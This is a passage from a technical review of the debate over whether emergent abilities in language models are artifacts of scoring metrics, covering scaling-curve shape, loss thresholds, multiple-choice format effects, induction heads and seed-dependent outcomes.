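In the critique's own algebra, the exact-match rate for a single answer of $L$ tokens is $e^{-L\bar{\ell}}$, so the average loss $\bar{\ell}$ and the exact-match rate are the same measurement on two scales. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls loss and token probability the "underlying metrics" and says that both follow a power law. But the probability is $e^{-\text{loss}}$, so if one of them follows a power law exactly, the other cannot. The loss is convenient to work with because training minimises it, it adds up across tokens, and its trend on general text is regular,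 but these properties don't make it the true measure of ability.

### What rescaling cannot remove

Some features of a scaling curve survive every strictly increasing transformation, meaning any relabelling of the vertical axis that keeps higher scores higher. Flat stretches stay flat because equal scores stay equal. A larger model that does worse than a smaller one still does worse. If every run scores either below 20 or above 70 percent, the range in between stays empty, although it may look narrower on the new axis.

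Threshold metrics can give different probabilities the same score, so they can show a flat stretch where the probabilities were rising. A flat stretch under a continuous metric is harder to dismiss, provided that the true scores are flat and the test is not too small to detect the differences. Researchers can check this by training several models of each size and testing whether the larger ones beat the smaller ones more often than chance. That comparison uses only the order of the scores, so it does not depend on how the metric is scaled.

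The Brier score is not a rescaling of accuracy either. In the earlier example with a strong rival option, the Brier score improved while the answer went from right to wrong, which cannot happen with an order-preserving rescaling of accuracy. When the mirage paper replaced accuracy with the Brier score for LaMDA, it therefore measured a different property of the outputs, namely how the models spread probability over the options. The models may still have begun to choose the right option more often than chance at a particular size, even though their probabilities had already been improving at smaller sizes.

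### The horizontal axis

The horizontal axis matters just as much. Suppose models with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 billion parameters score 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. On a logarithmic axis, the scores form a straight line. On a linear axis, the first 20-point gain takes up less than 1 percent of the width and the last takes up 90 percent, so the curve rises steeply and then flattens.

Plotting scores against compute, loss or training steps instead of parameters can change the order of the models as well as the spacing between them. For example, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on ten times as much text as a 13-billion-parameter model takes more compute to train. Wei and colleagues mostly plot scores against training compute, whereas Du and colleagues look for thresholds in pre-training loss, so a jump on one of these axes may not appear on the other.

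In phase transitions in physics, such as water freezing or boiling, the control variable is typically a single quantity like temperature. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, contrast this with "scale" in language models, which stands for a huge body of interdependent text, a huge number of interdependent parameters, or both. Something else that changed along with size, such as the quality of the text, may therefore have caused a jump. To rule this out, developers would have to train a family of models in which only one factor varies.

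### Breaks in value and bends in slope

A "real jump" can mean that the score changes discontinuously, that the curve bends, that otherwise identical training runs end in separate groups, or that the model has acquired a new internal mechanism. Each of these claims can be true without the others, and each needs its own evidence.

A break in value means that the score skips a range as model size increases. A handful of models cannot establish this, because a continuous curve can pass through any finite set of points. Researchers can only narrow the interval in which the rise occurs. If the score rises 40 points between 10 and 20 billion parameters, they can train a model with 14 billion. With enough intermediate sizes, a steep but continuous rise splits into smaller steps, while a true break still appears as one large jump between neighboring sizes. Scores also vary between seeds, so each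 size needs several training runs.

Zhao proposes a test that does not require any finite model to jump. It plots ability against some condition $\lambda$, such as the variety of the training tasks, with a separate curve for each model scale $s$. Near a critical value $\lambda_c$, the curves should approximately follow

$$A_s(\lambda) = F\big((\lambda-\lambda_c)\,s^{1/\nu}\big)$$

where $F$ is a fixed smooth function and $\nu$ is a constant. Every curve is smooth, but the rise gets narrower in proportion to $s^{-1/\nu}$ and approaches a step. If $\nu$ is 1, a tenfold increase in scale makes the rise ten times narrower. Rescaling the vertical axis changes $F$ but leaves $\lambda_c$ and $\nu$ alone, so this test avoids the problem with steepness. The usual graph of an emergent ability cannot supply the evidence, because it has only one curve, with scale itself on the horizontal axis.

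A bend is a weaker claim than a break, since the slope changes but the score skips nothing. Many scaling curves start flat, near the initial performance, before they begin to follow a power law, as *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes. A single power law cannot fit such a curve. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, therefore join several power laws smoothly together:

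$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\,g_1(x)\,g_2(x)\cdots g_n(x), \qquad g_i(x) = \big[1+(x/d_i)^{1/f_i}\big]^{-f_i c_i}$$

Here $y$ is a performance measure such as the loss, $x$ is the quantity that grows, and $a$ is the limit that $y$ approaches. The constant $b$ sets the height of the curve, and $c_0$ sets its first slope on logarithmic axes. The curve has $n$ bends, which the paper calls breaks, and each factor $g_i$ produces one. Bend $i$ lies at $x = d_i$ and changes the slope by $c_i$. A smaller $f_i$ makes the bend sharper.

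The next table shows two made-up curves that are flat at first and then fall as $1/x$. They differ only in how sharply they bend.

| Scale as a multiple of $d_1$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, gentle bend ($f_1 = 1$) | 0.909 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.091 |
| Loss, sharp bend ($f_1 = 0.1$) | 1.000 | 0.9999 | 0.933 | 0.500 | 0.100 |

Neither curve jumps, but at half the scale where the bend occurs, the gentle curve has already fallen by a third and the sharp one by only 0.01 percent. A forecaster would have to measure the loss to one part in 10,000 at that point to predict the sharp bend.

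Caballero and colleagues found the same difficulty in practice. They trained small transformers on 144 to 1,008 examples of four-digit addition, averaging more than 1,000 runs at each size. The curve bent near 415 examples. They could extrapolate it accurately only if they included runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a noiseless simulation, they needed points up to 415.

The formula can fit any smooth curve if it has enough segments, so a good fit alone does not show that the curve has a bend. A better test is whether the formula predicts the performance of larger models that were left out of the fit. On a benchmark of 20 language and translation tasks, this formula extrapolated most accurately on 75 percent of the tasks, while the best of four rival formulas did so on 10 percent.

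But the test needs a lot of data. A curve with one bend has six constants, so the four GPT-3 models in the mirage paper are too few to determine it. The original GPT-3 paper reported results for eight sizes, and Caballero and colleagues fitted the curve to seven of them to predict the eighth and largest. Their predictions were accurate on some tasks. On many others, the results varied so much between runs that they would have needed considerably more sizes.

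They also define emergence as any curve with at least one bend, and they say every graph in their paper fits this definition. That is too broad to distinguish a surprising ability from an ordinary change in the rate of improvement. Rescaling the axes can also straighten a smooth bend, unless the curve starts out truly flat or reverses direction.

### Separate outcomes and internal changes

Runs that differ only in seed avoid the problem of steepness, because they are all the same size. If their scores fall into two groups, and the gap between them stays empty as researchers add runs, then small random differences in training have led to distinct outcomes.

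Two peaks in a histogram are weaker evidence than an empty range, because a change of scale can turn one peak into two. Suppose that the log-odds of a correct answer, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, vary between runs in a normal distribution with one peak at zero and a standard deviation of 3. On the scale of $p$, the same runs form two peaks, with 23 percent below 0.1, 23 percent above 0.9, and only about 5 percent between 0.4 and 0.5.

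*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that addition models still form two clusters when they are scored on a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token of the answer. This rules out thresholding as the only cause of the clusters, though an empty range between them would be stronger evidence than two peaks.

Even when runs split into separate outcomes, the average score rises slowly with size if the share of successful runs does. The addition curve of Caballero and colleagues averages 1,000 runs per point, so it does not show whether individual runs improved gradually or all at once.

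To show that a model has a new internal mechanism, researchers need evidence from inside the network. Zhao asks for a circuit or feature (an identifiable part of the network's computation) that predicts the ability. The ability should disappear when researchers disable that part and return when they restore it. A simplified mathematical model should also predict the threshold.

Disabling a circuit in a finished model shows only that the model now depends on it. To show that the circuit's formation produced the ability, researchers have to intervene in that formation, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). For example, researchers can change the architecture so that the circuit forms more easily, then check whether the ability appears earlier.

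A model's internal mechanism and its behaviour can also change at different speeds. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and much later begins to solve new ones. The general solution builds up gradually inside the network before test accuracy jumps. Barez and colleagues also describe experiments in which many components improved gradually but their combined effect rose sharply. A jump in behaviour is therefore poor evidence of a sudden internal change, though it is not an artifact of the metric just because the internal change was gradual.

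Another approach is to look for several measures that change together. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) argues that simultaneous jumps in continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, point to a genuine reorganisation. Simultaneous jumps are better evidence than one steep curve, but the steepest point of a curve moves when its scale changes, so the timing is secure only where a flat stretch ends or a curve reverses. Measures of word length and vocabulary may also move together simply because both describe the same text.

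### The complex-systems standard

Krakauer and colleagues apply a stricter standard from complexity science, the study of how many interacting parts produce collective behaviour. They require a coarse-graining, which is a small set of higher-level variables that predicts a system's behaviour without the underlying details. Their example is a fluid. Physicists can describe its flow with bulk quantities such as mass and pressure instead of the position and momentum of every molecule. Such a description can become possible gradually, so emergence in this sense does not require a jump.

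A jump does not establish emergence either. A computer program may fail until a programmer adds the last control loop, and then suddenly work. Krakauer and colleagues do not count this as emergence, because completing a program does not create a simpler description of how it works.

They list five conditions and use the term when at least some of them hold:

- adding more parts produces a new organisation that has a simpler description;
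- a rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces one;
- the system uses compressed internal representations;
- it discovers new basic elements with which to encode regularities;
- abilities from one task help it solve different ones.

Training adjusts every parameter of a language model to fit human text, so on this view, its outward behaviour alone cannot show that an ability is emergent. Researchers would have to identify the higher-level variables inside the network and show that these explain the ability.

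Few cases come close to showing emergence in the model itself. OthelloGPT is a transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, and researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues consider this a possible example of emergence through compression, although it involved no increase in scale. But another study described the representation as a "bag of heuristics", and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to predict moves. Krakauer and colleagues therefore leave the case open.

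This standard suits claims about internal mechanisms, but the dispute began with a different question. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that "emergence" has many meanings and chose a definition based on the difference between smaller and larger models. Krakauer and colleagues accept that there is no single agreed definition. They can recommend theirs, but a claim that fails to meet it can still be true under another. If an ability appears without warning at some model size, developers have failed to predict it, whether or not a compact internal theory later explains it. Researchers also know so little about the internals of language models that most abilities would fail the standard for lack of evidence.

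A different definition of emergence can even lead to the opposite conclusion. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the philosopher Vladimír Havlík also argues that the debate over metrics misses what emergence is, but he concludes that the abilities of neural networks are genuinely emergent. He argues that they arise from the joint activity of many simple units, so the ability to recognise a cat belongs to the whole network and not to any one neuron or layer. But this is true of small networks as well as large ones, so this sense of emergence cannot explain why an ability would appear only in large ones.

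## Thresholds that remain under continuous metrics

If a score stays flat under a continuous metric before it starts to rise, the scoring rule is unlikely to be the cause of the threshold. Du and colleagues found this pattern on two exam benchmarks, which makes their work the most direct empirical reply to the mirage paper. The curves bend rather than jump, however, and part of the bend may come from models learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

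### Comparing models at equal loss

Du and colleagues plotted scores against pre-training loss, which reflects both model size and training, instead of against size or compute. Size alone is a poor measure of how much a model has learned. Meta's LLaMA-13B can outperform GPT-3 on MMLU with a thirteenth of the parameters and less compute, because it trained on more text and better-filtered text.

They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and architecture. The two smaller models saw 3 trillion tokens and the largest 2.5 trillion. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, for a total of roughly 200 across the three models.

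A mid-training checkpoint differs slightly from a finished model, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run. Du and colleagues therefore also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. These models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

The twelve benchmarks cover six kinds of task, each in English and Chinese: general knowledge, predicting what is likely to follow a described event, reading comprehension, working out what pronouns refer to, exam questions, and school mathematics. On all of them, models with the same loss got about the same score, whatever their size. On most tasks, the models did not fall on a single curve when the researchers plotted scores against compute instead of loss.

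Eight benchmarks improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the mathematics benchmark GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Scores on these stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which they improved. None of the 28 smaller models clearly rose above chance on these four.

### A bend that can look like a leap

Du and colleagues propose a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. They write the score above chance as a function of the loss $L$:

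$$\text{score above chance} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\eta$ is the threshold, and $f$ rises as the loss falls. Since $f$ can start from zero at $\eta$, the definition doesn't require a jump. The paper that proposed this definition reports that performance "gradually climbs" below a loss of 2.2. The slope changes there but performance doesn't jump, so the results support a threshold but not the sharpness that the mirage paper disputed.

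A gradual decline in loss can still look like a sudden drop when plotted against model size. As a rough guide, Kaplan and colleagues' exponent implies that if a model has a loss of 2.2, one ten times as large would have a loss of about 1.85. If a developer trained only those two sizes, the whole decline would appear as one step.

The four benchmarks are two pairs, one of multiple-choice exams and one of the same mathematics problems in two languages, so their shared threshold is less surprising than Du and colleagues suggest. The abilities also need not appear at exactly the same point. "About 2.2" could mean any loss between 2.15 and 2.25, which with Kaplan's exponent corresponds to a nearly twofold range of model sizes.

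The evidence for the threshold comes from a single series of three models. The researchers also examined LLaMA and Pythia, where scores again mostly followed the loss regardless of model size, but they could not test the threshold on either family. According to them, the largest Pythia model does not beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta published no checkpoints or training curves on those benchmarks for LLaMA. Three BIG-Bench tasks from Wei and colleagues' catalogue also showed a tipping point, but in the same three models.

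### The retest with continuous metrics

Du and colleagues tested whether the flat stretch was an artifact of accuracy by rescoring the checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval with the Brier score and the probability of the correct option. All three metrics improved once the loss fell below the threshold. The Brier score had also been improving before that, but they discount this gain because the score was still no better than 0.75, the value for uniform guessing.

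The probability of the correct option is the cleaner test. In the earlier formula for the Brier score, $1 - 2p_{\text{correct}} + \sum_i p_i^2$, only the middle term depends on which option is correct. Shuffling the answer key at random would therefore change only that term. When the correct answers are spread evenly over four positions, the average difference is

$$\text{Brier}_{\text{true key}} - \text{Brier}_{\text{shuffled key}} = -2\,(\bar{p}_{\text{correct}} - 0.25)$$

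where $\bar{p}_{\text{correct}}$ is the average probability of the correct option. A model that ignores the questions has an average of exactly 0.25, however strongly it prefers one letter. A fall in the Brier score while this average stays at 0.25 therefore shows only that the model is spreading its probability more evenly.

The flat stretch could still contain improvements too small to detect. MMLU's test set has 14,042 questions, so a guessing model's accuracy varies by about 0.4 percentage points by chance. On C-Eval's 1,346 questions, it varies by about 1.2 points. Opposite trends on easy and hard questions, like those Wu and Lo reported, could also cancel out in the average. Even so, the retest is strong evidence that converting probabilities to accuracy did not create the threshold on these two benchmarks.

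It does not cover GSM8K, where the researchers used only exact match. The model writes out its reasoning before the final answer, so one wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. The metric-artifact critique predicts that accuracy will stay near zero over a long range of model scales in this situation.

The published correlations fit that explanation. Across the checkpoints, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.975 on GSM8K, about as strong as the −0.977 on the reading benchmark RACE, which improved from the start. On MMLU it was only −0.804. A GSM8K score that rose slowly from near zero almost throughout would produce such a strong rank correlation, but so would one with a short flat stretch, so the correlation alone can't distinguish the two. Measuring the probability of correct answers on the saved checkpoints would help.

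### The conflict with the LaMDA result

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, LaMDA's emergent abilities disappeared when they replaced multiple-choice accuracy with the Brier score. In an appendix, Du and colleagues suspect that the Brier scores in Schaeffer's graph had been divided by the number of options. Without that division, the smallest model's score of 0.25 on the Swahili proverbs task would be far too good, since uniform guessing gives at least 0.5 on any multiple-choice question.

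The four tasks in the graph have two, two, four and five options. After the division, uniform guessing would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16. Du and colleagues find that only the largest LaMDA model did better than these baselines. If so, the smaller models' smooth improvement would show only that they were becoming less overconfident, and the ability itself would still appear only in the largest model.

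The inference about the division is plausible, but it rests on values read from a graph. A Brier score worse than guessing can also come from overconfidence rather than lack of skill. Researchers could resolve the conflict by measuring the probability each model assigns to the correct option. LaMDA's outputs are available through BIG-Bench, so they could compare each model's average probability with its average under a shuffled answer key. A steady rise across the smaller models would support the mirage paper, and no rise until the largest model would support Du and colleagues.

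The appendix also responds to *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022). That paper evaluated checkpoints of six OPT models from Meta, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench. Models with the same perplexity ($e^{\text{loss}}$) on general text got similar average scores regardless of size, as in Du and colleagues' experiments.

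Xia and colleagues looked separately at six tasks with reported breakthroughs. Accuracy on these tasks rose strongly once perplexity on general text fell below 8, a loss of about 2.08. In the 30- and 175-billion-parameter models, the perplexities of correct and wrong options fell together until that point, then began to diverge.

The two groups draw opposite conclusions from this. Xia and colleagues see support for the mirage paper, because the apparent jumps between finished models became smooth growth when they plotted all the checkpoints. Du and colleagues object that the perplexity of the correct option is the wrong metric, since a model has to tell correct options from wrong ones, and they argue that the late separation supports emergence.

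The objection to the metric is sound, but the late separation is weaker evidence than it seems, because Xia and colleagues appear to describe it also on tasks where accuracy rose gradually. A score that stays low and then rises continuously would fit both descriptions of the breakthrough tasks. Xia and colleagues emphasize the continuous rise, while Du and colleagues emphasize the point where it starts.

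### Knowledge or option letters

To answer an MMLU question in the usual format, a model has to know the answer and match it to one of the letters A to D. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* attributes the emergent trend on MMLU to learning the format. Researchers can test knowledge without the letters by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the full text of each option, a method often called the cloze format.

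*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, reports MMLU scores for OLMo-7B-0424 during training in both the cloze and letter formats. The cloze score was above chance early on. The letter score stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, then rose and overtook the cloze score, which levelled off. Judged by the letter score alone, the model would have seemed to have no knowledge of the subjects until then.

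Other models show the same gap. Gu and colleagues compared 15 models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The eight weakest scored near chance when answering with letters but above chance in the cloze format. On MMLU, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters scored 37.7 percent in the cloze format, although Du and colleagues describe the largest Pythia model as no better than chance.

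One of the original examples of emergence is the rise on MMLU between the Chinchilla models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) reports that the 7-billion model does beat chance, but only when it is scored on the text of the options rather than their letters. The researchers also built a task that needs no factual knowledge, picking the option that contains a given random token. They tested models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters, and only the largest beat chance. At least part of the published jump therefore came from the ability to use option letters.

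*A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026) gives an extreme example of how models can differ while accuracy stays flat. On 2,000 MMLU questions, all 435 small models scored within five questions of 24.2 percent because the most probable letter never changed. The log-probabilities still differed between models on every question.

The continuous retest can't distinguish a model that hasn't learned an answer from one that has learned it but can't match it to a letter. Both give the correct letter no more probability than the others, so the probability of the correct option stays at 0.25, as does accuracy. The retest rules out the metric as the source of the threshold on MMLU and C-Eval, but it doesn't rule out the multiple-choice format.

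Two of Du and colleagues' results suggest that format does not fully explain the threshold. GSM8K has no option letters, but its scores began to rise at about the same loss. RACE uses multiple-choice prompts similar to MMLU's, but its scores improved from the start. The researchers attributed this to easier questions, since the answer is in a passage the model can read. Their description does not specify whether they scored RACE by letter, but if they did, their models could already use letters before the loss reached 2.2. Rescoring the checkpoints on MMLU in the cloze format would test the effect of format directly. If the scores rose at a higher loss than with letters, format was delaying them.

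A model could also get a cloze score above 25 percent without knowing the subject, because correct options may be longer or more naturally worded than wrong ones. Scoring the options without the question would show how much these cues contribute.

Learning to use option letters is still a change in the model. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) examined how models answer questions whose options are labeled with unusual letters such as Q, Z, R and X. The models first assigned high values to the usual letters, A to D, and switched to the letters in the prompt only in later layers. If small models lack this ability and large ones have it, it can count as emergent under the 2022 definition, though it is much narrower than knowledge of 57 exam subjects.

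### Whether the threshold carries over to other models

Models vary widely in how much training they need to learn option letters. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that a model with 1.7 billion parameters rose above chance on MMLU when answering with letters only after 6 trillion tokens, fifteen times as many as OLMo-7B-0424 needed. According to *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), models with fewer than about 2 billion parameters often struggle with the format, but the difficulty largely disappears after more than 10 trillion tokens. More training can make up for smaller size, which is one reason to compare models by loss.

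Emergence also depends on the type of training text. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied what happens when developers use knowledge of the tests to choose training data, without including the test questions themselves. When they adjusted for this, emergent behaviour largely vanished, including in cases that the choice of metric could not explain. According to a summary from their institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, MMLU accuracy then began to rise at much smaller scale.

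Du and colleagues trained their three models on the same mixture of text, so differences in training data cannot explain why the models share a threshold. But the amount of exam-like material in that mixture may have set the threshold at 2.2. Training a second series of models with more exam questions would show whether the threshold changes.

The number 2.2 also depends on the tokenizer. If the average token has four characters, a loss of 2.2 per token is 0.55 per character. With five-character tokens, the same loss per character would be 2.75 per token. The number depends on the corpus too, because text that is easier to predict lowers the loss without making the model more capable. Du and colleagues acknowledge that losses from different corpora are not directly comparable, and suggest measuring all models on one public text with a correction for the tokenizer. Their threshold may therefore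 be close to Xia and colleagues' 2.08 only by coincidence.

The closest thing to a replication is *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), a study of small models trained to predict sequences produced by mathematical systems. Larger models needed fewer training examples to learn to resume an earlier sequence, but models of every size learned to do so at a loss of about 0.065. Their ability to continue a sequence already under way began to improve at a loss slightly above 0.1. These results support comparing models by loss, though the two related abilities had different thresholds. The study did not test whether MMLU or GSM8K has a fixed threshold in ordinary language models.

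Loss may not fully determine ability even when the text and tokenizer are the same. Berti and colleagues note in their survey that the relationship between loss and ability can break down completely when the test material differs from the training text. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) cites earlier evidence that when models of the same size are trained from different seeds, some solve a task reliably and others fail entirely. If these models have nearly equal losses, as one would expect from otherwise identical runs, then a low enough loss makes an ability possible but does not guarantee it.

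## Sudden changes in the loss during training and between runs

The metric-artifact critique assumes that continuous quantities such as the loss improve smoothly and that only the score jumps. Researchers have recorded cases in which these quantities also change abruptly. Most of these cases involved tracking a single model through training rather than comparing finished models of different sizes, and most of the models were small.

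### Induction heads

The best-known case is a year older than the mirage paper. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied how much a language model's predictions improve as it gets further into a text, which they call in-context learning. They measured it as a difference between two losses:

$$\text{in-context learning score} = \text{loss at the 500th token} - \text{loss at the 50th token}$$

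The score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. A model with a loss of 3.2 at the 50th token and 2.8 at the 500th scores −0.4, and one that gains nothing from the extra 450 tokens scores about zero. The score has no threshold, yet it changed abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, in every model with more than one layer. The overall training loss showed only a small bump in the same window.

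Olsson and colleagues traced the change to attention heads, the components of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. A head in an early layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so the record on "Lovelace" is "Ada". A head in a later layer, the induction head, attends to an earlier token whose record matches the current token. Here that token is "Lovelace", so the head raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next. The procedure works for any repeated pair, even one that never occurred in training. It needs two layers because the later head uses the records that the earlier one adds.

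The timing alone does not show that induction heads cause the improvement. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Olsson's group, which Barez and colleagues describe in their survey. The group changed the architecture so that when a head searched the tokens, each one already carried information about the token before it. An induction head could then work within a single layer. One-layer models acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and in deeper models the sudden change came earlier. One would expect both results if the heads are the cause.

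Olsson and colleagues call their causal evidence strong only for small models built entirely from attention layers. Their evidence for larger models of the usual design is correlational. Two years later, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) still called the match in timing an "interesting coincidence" and noted that little was known about how the heads form. According to Barez and colleagues, the sharp change in Singh and Moskovitz's controlled experiments was largely the sum of gradual changes in many heads.

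A toy task helps explain why the loss can stay level and then drop. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* trained transformers on sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The models first gave every symbol the same probability, then learned to count how often each symbol had occurred in the sequence so far, and finally switched rapidly to counting pairs of adjacent symbols. In a sequence of As and Bs where B is always followed by A, and A is followed by A or B equally often, equal probabilities give an average loss of 0.69, counting single symbols gives 0.64, and counting pairs gives 0.46. The paper reports evidence that the simpler solution delays the better one, so a model can stay at an intermediate loss for a while before the large drop.

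### Gradual causes of an abrupt loss

The loss can drop abruptly even when the network is changing gradually. In the essay *Emergent abilities and grokking*, Barak describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues trained a network to report whether the number of ones at certain positions in a string was odd or even. The network had to learn from examples which positions counted. Someone who knows all the positions but one still does no better than guessing on random strings, because the unknown digit reverses the answer half the time. Partial progress therefore barely improves performance. The error rate and the loss both dropped abruptly, although the network's weights on the relevant positions had been growing gradually.

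This result counts against a simple version of the critique, in which replacing accuracy with a continuous metric reveals the underlying progress. Here the loss jumped too, and researchers could see the progress only in the weights. But the result also partly supports the critics, because the learning was gradual, even though no scoring rule produced the jump.

### Syntax in masked language models

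In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues studied masked language models, which fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. During training, some attention heads learn to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The researchers tracked how well the heads' attention matched these links.

The researchers found two breaks in close succession. First, the match with grammar spiked as the loss began to fall steeply. The match then levelled off while the loss kept falling, and the models' grammatical abilities improved. Both breaks remained with continuous metrics, a result the researchers explicitly contrast with the findings of Schaeffer and colleagues.

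They also suppressed the grammatical attention pattern during training, which delayed the abilities that normally follow it, as Barez and colleagues report. So the pattern is more than a by-product of better predictions. Their study is one of the clearest published counterexamples to the claim that continuous metrics always remove a jump, although it concerns changes during training, in a different kind of model from those on Wei's list.

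### Two groups of runs

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* examines model size rather than training time. Most scaling curves use one training run per size, but the researchers trained small transformers from 200 different seeds at each size. The models had between 1 and 12 layers, or between 1 and 12 attention heads per layer. They learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. Markers for each digit's position and answers written in reverse order made the task easier than ordinary addition.

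At the smallest sizes, every run failed on the longer sums. At three layers, or at two heads per layer, some runs suddenly succeeded, and at many sizes from there up, the runs split into a low-accuracy group and a high-accuracy group. As the models grew, more runs landed in the high-accuracy group and their average accuracy improved.

To see how this affects a scaling curve, suppose that failed runs score 0 percent, successful runs score 90 percent, and the share of successful runs rises by 20 percentage points with each step up in model size.

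| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of successful runs (%) | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Average score of all runs | 0 | 18 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| One run per size, first example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| One run per size, second example | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

The average rises in a straight line, but no single run scores 18 or 36. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 58 percent chance of seeing zeros followed by 90s, with the jump at any size from the second to the fifth. In nearly all other cases the curve falls back at least once, as in the second example. The jump in such a curve is real in the sense that one model can do the sums and the other can't, but its position is largely luck.

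Averaging over many runs does not always make the curve smooth. If the share of successful runs rose from 5 to 80 percent in one step, the average would jump too. The share can also fall, which can make larger models appear to lose ability. This happened on a second task, counting from one number to another, where the average score dropped and then recovered as the models grew wider, while the average among successful runs kept improving.

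### The groups under a continuous score

Exact match could have produced the two groups, since a single wrong digit in a long answer costs all the credit. The researchers therefore replaced it with the largest loss on any token of the answer, averaged over the test set $X$:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\max_i \, \ell_i(x)$$

Here $\ell_i(x)$ is the loss on token $i$ of answer $x$, given the correct earlier tokens. This quantity changes smoothly when the probabilities do, even when a different token becomes the worst one. The runs still formed two groups, as they did when the researchers used the lowest probability of any token.

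One possible objection to using the largest loss is that it resembles exact match, since both depend on the worst digit. The average over all digits would be closer to what Schaeffer and colleagues recommend, but the researchers avoided it because errors are rare and the average hides them. Suppose a failing model has a loss of 4.61 on one digit of a 41-digit answer and 0.01 on the others, while a successful model has 0.01 on all of them. The largest losses are 4.61 and 0.01, and the averages are 0.12 and 0.01. Averaging makes the gap much smaller, but the failing model's loss is still about 12 times the successful model's. In this example, using the maximum makes the two groups easier to see but does not create them.

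The evidence is weaker on the counting task. The failing runs spread out more under the continuous score, and at the size where the split was clearest, they formed a wide hump instead of a tight cluster.

These findings pose problems for both sides. The division between runs remained under a continuous metric, contrary to what the critique would lead one to expect. But success first became possible at a smaller size than the one at which most runs succeeded, so someone who saw a jump in a single series of runs and concluded that smaller models lacked the capacity would often be wrong.

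### MMLU with reinitialised layers

Training a large language model from scratch dozens of times costs too much, so *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* started from Alibaba's existing Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, for its test on MMLU. The researchers replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU training questions. They repeated this with 80 different random starts for the main comparisons.

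The smaller model's results depended on the share of MMLU questions in its training data. With a share of 5 percent, most runs scored near 0 percent, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, because the models did not answer in the required format. With a share of 10 percent, the runs split into a group near zero and a group that scored 25 percent or more. With a share above 20 percent, all 80 runs scored around chance level or better. The larger model's runs all did so with a share of only 10 percent.

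The researchers then measured the loss instead of accuracy and applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures the largest gap between the distribution of the data and the single-peaked distribution that fits it best. For the smaller model on the 10 percent mixture, the result was significant at $p < 0.001$, meaning that if the losses came from a distribution with one peak, a gap that large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The ordinary training loss of the same 80 runs had a single, nearly symmetric peak, so general differences in the quality of the runs do not explain the split.

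The runs with 5 percent MMLU data all had accuracy close to zero, but their losses formed separate groups. The continuous metric thus showed a division that the threshold metric hid, which is the reverse of the pattern in the mirage paper.

The test supports a split in the losses, but the runs differ mainly in whether the model can answer in the right format. The runs also shared most of their initial parameters, so they are not a fair sample of independent pre-training runs. A second peak is also weaker evidence of distinct outcomes than an empty range between the groups.

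A third experiment trained models from scratch on artificial English sentences, with 80 seeds per setting. The models had to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary instead and gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules fit the training questions, so only the test could distinguish them.

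With three layers, most runs scored around 70 percent, which means they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100 percent and some scored zero. Greater size made the models more systematic, but those that scored zero had learned the wrong rule as firmly as the others had learned the intended one. The split between runs was again significant when measured by the loss.

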